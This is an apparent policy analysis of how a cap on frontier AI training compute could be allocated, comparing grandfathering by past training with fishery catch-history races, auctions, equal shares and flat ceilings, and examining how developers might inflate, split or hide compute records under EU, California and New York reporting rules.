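Bornstein and Bedi describe grandfathering, which in carbon markets gives each company a fixed fraction of its past emissions. But they prefer benchmarking, which they say is more common in existing markets:

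allowance = output × benchmark × assistance factor

For a steel company, output would be tonnes of steel, and the benchmark would be the carbon dioxide that an efficient producer emits per tonne. For an AI company, output would be the number of operations it uses, and the benchmark would be watts per operation. The assistance factor is normally 1, but the regulator can raise or lower it for a particular company.

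This still rewards past use, because a company uses up operations rather than selling them as it would steel. A company that exactly meets the benchmark gets enough power to repeat the operations it has run, so running 20% more earns it a 20% larger allowance. A company that needs 20% less power than the benchmark gets enough for 1.25 operations for each one it ran, and it can sell any allowance it doesn't need.

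Bornstein and Bedi prove that companies would run fewer operations under their scheme. If an operation costs a, and the allowance it uses up would sell for b, each operation really costs the company a + b. But the proof covers a single year and treats the allowance as fixed. Suppose each operation also earns r operations of allowance next year, and δ is the discount factor. The real cost is then

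a + b(1 − δr)

With δ at 0.9, a company that exactly meets the benchmark has r = 1 and faces a cost of a + 0.1b, so nine-tenths of the deterrent is gone. For the more efficient company, r is 1.25 and the cost is a − 0.125b, so it would run more operations than it would without the scheme. A stricter benchmark would restore only part of the deterrent.

Other plans for a total limit avoid this problem by selling the rights. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) proposes a cap on the compute available for high-stakes training runs, with tradable permits and auctions. Developers would get no credit for past training, but those with better safeguards would need fewer permits for the same run.

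In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the United States and China limit the growth of computing power and robots. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, quotes a limit of fourfold annual growth in the production of both. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who summarise an interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo, instead describe countries using tradable compute limits to hold growth to one doubling a year. Buteau writes in *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast* that governments would auction the permits.

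Even if each country auctions its allowances domestically, the countries must still agree on how much each one gets. The LessWrong review predicts that this will be the hardest part of the deal, at least for robots. A per-person limit would shrink China's lead, while the United States would object to limits based on what each country already has. Limiting growth from existing stocks would in effect be grandfathering, and it would give both countries a reason to build up their stocks beforehand.

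The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that US companies spend at least 70% of their compute on outside customers and 25% on safety research that they publish. The last 5% could go to making models more capable. Because that 5% is a share of its total compute, a company could do more capabilities research by owning more chips. It would have to add 20 units of compute to gain one for that research, but 14 of the other 19 could earn money from customers. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a hard cap on research compute, a progressive tax below the cap, and a limit on the size of individual training runs.

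Most treaty proposals that set a number apply the same threshold to everyone. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international agreements. Four set a ceiling on training compute, one at 10²⁴ FLOP, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷, while the other four dealt mainly with verification. The lowest ceiling comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which would also monitor training runs above 10²² FLOP. Bornstein and Bedi report that the largest models were approaching 10²⁷ FLOP in early 2026, so MIRI's ceiling is about a thousandth of that. Another draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, also relies on a single limit for everyone.

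A threshold like these sets the same ceiling for every developer, whatever its training record, so developers gain nothing by building up history. They might still hurry to finish large models before a ban if the agreement let them keep what they had trained. Fishers did something similar in a planned marine reserve, where fishing pressure more than doubled before the area closed to fishing.

None of these plans would allocate training compute according to past training, and no other published plan seems to either. A race for training history is therefore hypothetical for now. A ceiling on the size of each run lets developers do as many runs as they like, so nobody has to decide who gets how much. But a cap on total training compute would force that decision. Bornstein and Bedi already argue that companies would move abroad if they had to buy allowances, and that equal shares would make a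 company like OpenAI turn away users. Boat owners made similar arguments against auctions and equal shares, and most regulators ended up basing quotas at least partly on past catch.

### Why the last year would count for so much

Landings in an established fishery are often fairly steady, but training compute grows very fast. Suppose a boat lands 10 tonnes in each of three qualifying years. If it lands 25% more in the last year, its history rises from 30 tonnes to 32.5, or by 8%. If a developer uses 1, 4 and 16 units of training compute in the same three years, a 25% rise in the last year raises its history from 21 units to 25, or by 19%, because the last year makes up 76% of the original total.

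The fourfold growth rate is only illustrative. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that the computing power behind frontier training runs (those for the most advanced models) grows by a factor of about 2.4 a year. The compute in each run has grown faster because runs have also been getting longer, but Epoch AI thinks runs of more than a year are unlikely. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the growth of OpenAI's total compute, which includes running models as well as training them, at about threefold a year between 2023 and 2025.

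| Yearly growth | Last year's share of a three-year history | Last year's share of a ten-year history | Three-year history gained from a 25% rise in the last year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (steady fishing) | 33% | 10% | 8% |
| 2.4 times | 63% | 58% | 16% |
| 3 times | 69% | 67% | 17% |
| 4 times | 76% | 75% | 19% |

A long qualifying period would therefore weaken the incentive to race much less than it does in a fishery. With steady landings, counting ten years instead of one cuts the reward for an extra tonne by 90%. If compute quadruples every year, the nine earlier years add only a third to the final year's total, and the reward for an extra unit of compute falls by 25%.

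Most of the extra training would probably come near the end of the period. A unit of compute counts the same in every year, but by the last year our example developer has sixteen times as much compute, and each unit is likely to be cheaper. A regulator watching for a race would see very little until shortly before the deadline.

An old cutoff is also more contentious when developers grow at different rates, because their shares then depend on which years count. Suppose two developers start with the same amount of compute, and one quadruples its compute each year while the other doubles it. After two years the first uses four times as much as the second, but an allocation based on the starting year would give them equal amounts. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are growing their compute faster than the industry as a whole, so those two companies would presumably argue for recent years.

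### Four developers and one cap

Frontier AI has a handful of large developers, whereas a fishery may have hundreds of boats. Suppose four developers each have the history of 21 units described above, and a regulator plans to divide a fixed amount of compute among them in proportion to their histories. Each expects 25%. If one of them adds 4 units in the last year, its share rises to 28.4% and the others drop to 23.9%. If all four add 4 units, each has 25 units out of 100 and still gets 25%.

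The race would cost the developers billions of dollars without changing anyone's share. Nvidia puts the total cost of a gigawatt of AI infrastructure at roughly $50 billion to $60 billion, according to Fortune's *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (2026). If a gigawatt provides 16 units of training a year and the equipment lasts five years, a year's use costs about $11 billion before electricity. Each developer would then spend about $2.8 billion on its 4 extra units, for a total of $11 billion. A developer that refused to join in would save that $2.8 billion, but its share would fall to 21.9%.

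Under the share formula used earlier for fishing, an extra unit of training earns V(1 − s)/H, where V is now the value of all the allowances, s is 25%, and H is 84 units. A unit costs about $0.7 billion. Even if the extra training produced nothing useful, the first unit would pay for itself once V reached about $77 billion. If developers saw only a one-in-four chance that the scheme would happen, V would have to reach about $308 billion.

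Nobody knows what the right to train would sell for, because the price depends on how tight the cap is. But $77 billion isn't much for a right that could last for years. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's president testified the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026 alone.

Having so few competitors weakens the race somewhat, because a developer with 25% of the training history keeps only 75% of the reward for adding another unit, while one with 5% keeps 95%. The companies that are behind therefore have the strongest reason to add each unit, though they may have less money to do so.

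Developers' actual shares depend on what the regulator counts. An older estimate in the AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* put Google's share of the world's advanced compute at about 15%, OpenAI's at 5–10% and the Chinese developer DeepSeek's at barely 1%. If the regulator had counted all of that compute, all three would have kept most of the reward for an extra unit. If it counted only frontier training, the biggest developers' shares would probably be much larger.

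The same estimate put America's compute at about five times China's. If those two countries divided a cap by past compute, America would have five-sixths of the history and would earn a sixth of V/H for each extra unit of compute. China would earn five-sixths of V/H, so its incentive to add a unit would be five times as strong.

Four companies could also agree more easily than a hundred boat owners not to race, although competition law might stop them. And they might find it cheaper to lobby over the formula than to train more. A developer that runs many small experiments would gain if the regulator counted all its research, while one that puts most of its compute into a few large runs would prefer that the regulator count only finished models.

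### How training differs from fishing

#### Counting what developers use up

The most important difference is probably that training history would measure what a developer uses rather than what it produces, as if a fishery allocated quota by how much diesel each boat had burned instead of how much fish it had caught.

An efficient developer would therefore do badly. One that found a way to train the same model with a third of the compute would record a third of the history. This matters a lot because the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year, according to an estimate cited by Barnett (2025). Developers usually put such savings into a bigger model, which would preserve their history. But a developer that wanted history could ignore the savings, or train a larger model than it needed.

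Developers could also build up history on purpose more easily than skippers, who have to find fish, because a developer with spare chips could simply repeat an old training run. This would strengthen the race. The American oil producers who drilled deeper wells to earn quota are probably a closer precedent than anything in fishing.

#### No stock to run down

A race for catch history eventually slows as fish become scarcer, but training doesn't use up anything comparable. One developer's training run doesn't make the next one harder, and what its researchers learn may make later runs cheaper.

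In the model of two countries sharing a fish stock, each had some reason to hold back, because extra fishing reduced the later quota. AI developers have no shared stock to deplete, so they would lack that reason unless the regulator announced that faster growth before the cap would lead to a tighter cap. This also strengthens the incentive to race, particularly for the largest developers.

#### A model is worth something

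Developers can recover part of the cost of an extra training run by selling access to the model, just as boat owners can sell their extra fish. The race would add only runs that would lose money without the prospect of a larger allowance, since developers would do profitable runs anyway. If customers covered half the cost of the extra training in the four-developer example, the first unit would be worth buying once the allowances were worth about $39 billion, instead of $77 billion.

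This also strengthens the race, although models lose value quickly. At the rate Barnett cites, a rival could match this year's model next year with about a third of the compute. A developer would therefore want to sell a model as soon as it had trained it, and a model trained only to build history would soon be worth little. Research may hold its value better. Barnett points out that researchers need compute for the experiments behind better algorithms, so if the regulator counted experiments, a developer could add to its history while learning something lasting.

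#### Shortages of chips and power

The supply of AI chips limits how far all developers can expand at once. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Expansion also depends on power for data centres. If all the developers tried to expand in the same year, they would spend part of their money on higher prices for the same chips, much as boat owners overspend under a strict catch limit.

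These shortages weaken the race, but developers can get round them. A developer can move chips from serving customers to training, much as an owner can send out an idle boat. It can also rent chips from others, since the frontier developers use less than half of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that the global stock of Nvidia computing power grows about 2.3-fold a year, so a 25% increase in training isn't large compared with a normal year's growth.

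Some companies that own many chips but have no training history, such as cloud providers, might start training models just to build a record. They would be like fishing boat owners with latent (unused) licences. They could follow a published method, even if nobody wanted the resulting model. A newcomer without chips would find it far harder to enter than a newcomer to fishing, who could buy a second-hand boat.

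#### Developers who are already racing

Commercial competition may leave little room for extra training. A developer that already uses every chip it can get has little room to add more, like a boat that already fishes every safe day. This is a strong reason to expect a smaller response than the share formula suggests. Such competition would also make a race for history hard to detect, as it was in the Alaskan halibut fishery.

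Most developers choose how to divide their compute between customers, experiments and large training runs. If only training earned future allowances, they would have a reason to move compute into training even if they couldn't get more chips. Customers would then pay more or wait longer.

#### Harm from the scaling itself

A race for catch history harms the stock, but managers can usually rebuild it by limiting later catches. Some proposed limits on AI training are meant to prevent harm that couldn't be undone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would restrict the scale of training on the grounds that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction if it arrives too soon. If that's right, a race for training history would hasten the AI that the cap is meant to delay. A regulator could later order developers to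 delete a model, but researchers would still know how to build it.

Any chips that companies had bought to build up their training history would remain too, and would add to the compute available if a slowdown agreement collapsed. Rodriguez and Cox report Kokotajlo's worry that developers would then resume racing with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as when they stopped.

Christoph points out that using compute isn't the same as causing harm. A developer that repeated last year's training run would waste electricity without making AI any more capable, so this would be the safest way to build up a training history as well as the most wasteful. Most developers would probably prefer to get a better model for their money, which would offset some of their costs but make the race more dangerous for everyone else.

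How serious that danger is depends on how much they add. If frontier training normally grows 2.4-fold a year, a 25% increase puts developers about three months ahead of schedule. If it grows fourfold, they gain about two months. That head start matters little if the cap then lasts for years, but it matters a lot if the cap was only meant to provide a few months' delay. The head start would also grow with every extension of the deadline.

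## Guarding a compute allocation against inflated history

Before a regulator can allocate compute by past training, it has to define training. Existing definitions come from rules that limit AI models or impose duties on large ones, so the people who wrote them mainly worried about developers reporting too little. If past training determined their allocation, developers would want to report as much as possible, and a broad definition that makes a limit stricter could let them claim more compute.

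### What counts as training

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) gives rules for adding up a model's training compute, with 10²⁷ FLOP as an example of a ceiling. An official works back from the finished model and counts every computation whose result could have changed it, including data preparation. The tracing stops where a person has significantly changed the input.

The total for a fine-tuned model, which is an existing model trained further, includes the original model's training. The total for a distilled model, which is trained on a larger model's output, includes the larger model's training. If people look at several trial runs and keep only one, the others don't count.

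These rules suit a ceiling, because a developer can't stay under it by splitting the work into stages. But if a regulator added up the totals for all of a developer's models, it would count some of the same work repeatedly. Suppose a developer spends 100 units of compute on a base model and 1 unit on each of ten fine-tuned versions. It has used 110 units, but each version's total is 101, so the ten versions add up to 1,010. For an allocation, the regulator would have to count each operation only once.

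The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) make some different choices.

| Computation | Aguirre | European Commission | How a developer could inflate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed or discarded runs | Left out if a person discarded them | Left out if they only taught staff something | Merge a failed run into the final model |
| Fine-tuning | Added to the base model | Added to the base model | Claim the base model again for each version |
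| Distillation | Both models count | Only the smaller model counts | Claim the larger model twice |
| Synthetic data (made by AI) | Counts | Counts, including discarded data, unless public | Generate far more than it needs |
| Reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts, but not the training of a separate scoring model | Run more attempts at each task |

Aguirre's exclusion for discarded runs applies only when a person chooses which run to keep. If software chooses, the discarded runs arguably affected the result, so a developer could add them to its record by automating the choice. Distillation could also lead two companies to claim the same training, much as Russia and Peru both reported some of the same jack mackerel.

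Synthetic data offers even more room for padding. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, and the compute for all 100 counts because the developer needed them to find the ten. A developer that wanted a larger compute record could generate 10,000 and still keep only ten. Reinforcement learning has a similar weakness. The model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the scores, and extra attempts use compute even if the model hardly improves.

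The Commission also counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. AI chips can typically do about twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones, so a developer could nearly double its recorded compute on the same chips by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit. Estimates only have to be accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, so a developer that had used 70 units could report 100. If three rivals had also used 70 units and reported 70, its share of the cap would be 32% instead of 25%.

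*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, recommends counting compute that directly updates a model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), with specific exclusions. A narrow version of this rule is probably best for an allocation. It would leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data and the model's attempts in reinforcement learning, which is unfair to developers that rely on them, but it would give developers fewer ways to inflate their totals.

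It wouldn't stop a developer from training on the same data repeatedly. A regulator couldn't treat repetition as proof that a developer was inflating its history either, since one model in the Commission's examples was trained 164 times on the same 61 billion tokens (small pieces of text that language models process).

### What developers already have to record

The European Union requires the most useful records. Annex XI of its AI Act, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, requires providers of general-purpose models to document the computing resources, training time and energy they used. The *Model Documentation Form*, part of a voluntary code of practice, has fields for the number of operations to two significant figures, the days of use for each type of chip, the energy in megawatt-hours and the measurement method.

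Developers give the compute figures to the EU's AI Office only when it requests them, and it may request only what it needs for its work under the AI Act. A regulator allocating compute would therefore probably need a new law to use the figures. Developers must also notify the Commission of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass that threshold within months.

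Amendments in July 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems. But Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes the duties for general-purpose models as already in force, with fines possible from 2 August.

The European records still have gaps. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 don't have to comply until 2 August 2027, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The AI Act's definition also leaves out models that a developer is still using only for research or prototyping, so the EU might have no record of a large model that a company trained but never released.

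American state laws are less helpful. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers must publish a report on each new model with its release date, languages and intended uses, but not its training compute, so readers can't tell from the report whether a model only just passed 10²⁶ or used fifty times as much. If developers cut information from a published document, they must keep it for five years, but the law has no similar rule for training logs.

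New York's RAISE Act uses almost the same definition and also leaves compute out of the published report. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. An earlier version covered distilled models, but the final one doesn't, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the state's new AI office may consider further reporting requirements for safety and transparency. It could perhaps ask for training compute on those grounds.

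Records made under these laws are good evidence against inflated claims for the same reason that a boat owner's tax returns are. A developer near a threshold has a reason to report less compute, because passing the threshold brings extra duties. If it later claims much more history than it reported to the AI Office, it has to explain the difference. The check is weaker for the largest models, which were so far above the threshold that reporting a higher figure would have brought their developers no extra duties.

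### Checking a training run

Suppose a developer claims 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP for a model with 1 trillion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens. For a standard language model that uses all its parameters on every token, the Commission gives the approximation

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

which matches the claim. The regulator can then compare this with the hardware, using

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

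where utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve. The Commission's examples assume 50%. At that rate, 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips would need about 94 days. If the cloud company's bill shows only 60 days, they would have had to run at 78%, and the official should ask how.

Electricity use provides another check. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 megawatts with roughly 10,000 H100s, so running 30,000 chips for 94 days would use around 67,000 megawatt-hours.

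| Evidence | What it can confirm | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's logs | Model size, data, dates | The claimant produced them |
| Cloud bills | Number of chips and hours rented | Chips the developer owns |
| Chip purchases | The most it could have computed | Whether it used the chips, and for what |
| Electricity meters | When a data centre was busy | Training or serving customers |
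| Satellite images | That a large data centre existed | What ran inside it |

Cloud bills are probably the best of these, because an outside company issued them for another purpose. Erben and colleagues point out that cloud companies could confirm usage without seeing a developer's secrets. But a cloud company that owns part of the developer, or trains its own models, may gain from a false bill, as some fish processors could have from false receipts.

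Chip ownership is harder to establish. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Many of the rest belong to smaller firms or Chinese companies, but hundreds of thousands or more have no known owner.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) suggests requiring cloud companies and developers to report training compute, and creating an international chip registry. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight treaty proposals, five of which include some reporting of compute use. Such reports would be very useful for an allocation, but they would cover only the years after reporting began.

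None of this evidence can separate useful training from waste. If a developer repeated last year's training run, the bills and meter readings would still be genuine. Three of the eight proposals would have inspectors rerun declared workloads, but a pointless run would pass that test too. Fishing records are better in this respect because a sales note shows that somebody wanted the fish.

A regulator could instead limit the credit for each model to the compute an efficient developer would have needed to reach the same test scores. Repeated runs would then earn no extra credit, but the rule would also encourage developers to build more capable models. A regulator mainly worried about safety might therefore tolerate some inflated history.

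### Choosing a control date for compute

A control date two years in the past gives a reasonable estimate of a fleet's present catch if landings are steady. But if training compute grows fourfold a year, developers used one-sixteenth as much two years ago as they do now. Limiting each developer to what it used then would cut training compute by 94%. Even at growth of 2.4 times a year, the cut would be 83%.

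The regulator can avoid this by allocating shares of a total cap. It sets the cap at whatever level it wants and uses the old records only to divide it. But the old ranking then decides who gets what, as this hypothetical example shows, with a cap equal to present use:

| Developer | Use at the control date | Use two years later | Allowance under a 900-unit cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early leader | 60 | 240 | 540 |
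| Fast grower | 30 | 480 | 270 |
| Smaller rival | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| Newcomer | 0 | 90 | 0 |

The early leader gets more than twice what it uses and can sell the surplus. The fast grower has to cut its training by 44% or buy allowances from a competitor. The newcomer has to stop training unless somebody sells it allowances.

The regulator could hold back a tenth of the cap for developers with no history, which in the example would be exactly enough for the newcomer. Like a minimum quota in fishing, the reserve would need its own cutoff date for entry.

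American judges accepted a gap of about seven years between the control date and the final rule for Pacific whiting. If training compute grew fourfold a year, it would rise about 16,000-fold in that time, and some of the biggest developers might not have existed at the start. A compute regulator would probably have to make the allocation within months of the control date.

A compute regulator could save time by collecting the records before settling the formula. The European Commission did something similar for a different purpose when it expected companies that were training or planning a model above its threshold on 2 August 2025 to notify it within two weeks. A compute regulator could announce a control date that takes effect the same day and give developers two weeks to declare all their training up to then. For runs still in progress, it would count only the operations finished by that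 date, so nobody could gain by making a run longer.

The regulator should avoid announcing the cutoff date for counting past compute use months in advance. The EU announced in advance that models released before August 2025 would get two extra years to comply with its rules, which gave developers a mild reason to release early. A lasting share of the world's training compute would give them a much stronger reason to inflate their use before the cutoff.

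### Rules that don't reward past training

A regulator could avoid most of these problems by ignoring history, but developers would then look for other ways around the rule.

| Rule | What scaling up beforehand would gain | What a developer might do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Shares by past training | A larger allowance | Pad its records |
| One ceiling for every model | A bigger model before the ban | Combine several smaller runs |
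| Equal allowances | Nothing, once it qualifies | Split into several firms |
| Auction | Nothing, beyond any extra profit to bid with | Move abroad |
| Reverse-grandfathering | A smaller allowance | Hide its training |

#### Combining smaller runs

Under a ceiling, a developer could train several models just below the limit and merge them. Both Aguirre's rules and the Commission's would count all the runs towards the merged model, so the broad definitions that make padding easy under an allocation help here. Aguirre would also let an international agency lower the ceiling if better algorithms made smaller runs more dangerous. That seems necessary, but developers who expected a lower ceiling would have a reason to finish their largest models before it took effect.

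#### Splitting into several firms

Suppose a cap is divided equally among four developers, so each gets a quarter. If one of them splits into three firms, there are six firms with a sixth each, and the owners of the developer that split control half of the cap. Splitting gains them nothing if the cap is allocated by history, because the three firms' combined history is the same as the original developer's.

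California and New York have dealt with a similar problem. Both apply their strictest duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including the revenue of any company under common control. New York will also require large private developers to name everyone who owns 5% or more, including recent former owners. These rules would cover an obvious subsidiary, but might not cover two nominally separate developers if the same investor owned 40% of each and supplied their chips, since it isn't clear that this amounts to control.

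Equal allowances also need a test of who qualifies. If companies qualified by training one model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, a cloud company that had never trained a model before could earn a full allowance with a single run.

#### Moving abroad

An auction gives developers the strongest reason to leave. Bornstein and Bedi note that many leading carbon markets, including the EU, China, California and South Korea, give out free allowances partly to keep companies from leaving. But free allowances discourage a company from leaving only if it would lose them by doing so.

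The regulator could instead require allowances for any model sold in the country, wherever the developer trained it. A developer that moved abroad would still need allowances to serve its old customers. New York's law similarly covers models deployed in the state as well as those developed there. The requirement wouldn't cover a company that kept its model for internal research, so Aguirre's proposed pause on the largest runs would also apply to any company using American-made chips.

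#### Hiding training

Reverse-grandfathering would give developers a reason to hide training rather than inflate it. A developer that loses allowance for each unit of training would call its runs experiments, rent chips under another company's name or train in a country that keeps no records. The regulator would need a definition as broad as Aguirre's and a reliable way to find hidden data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites may miss those below about 10 megawatts, although a developer would need many sites that small to hide a frontier run. Developers would again gain by splitting into several companies, because each would receive the flat grant.

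#### Buying allowances to block rivals

Auctions look like the best choice if the regulator can cover models trained abroad, since it would only have to measure current training, not past training. The main drawback is that frontier AI has so few developers that the richest one might buy more than it needs just to stop a rival from training. The regulator could limit each bidder to, say, 40% of the cap, but it would then have to check which bidders belong to the same company.
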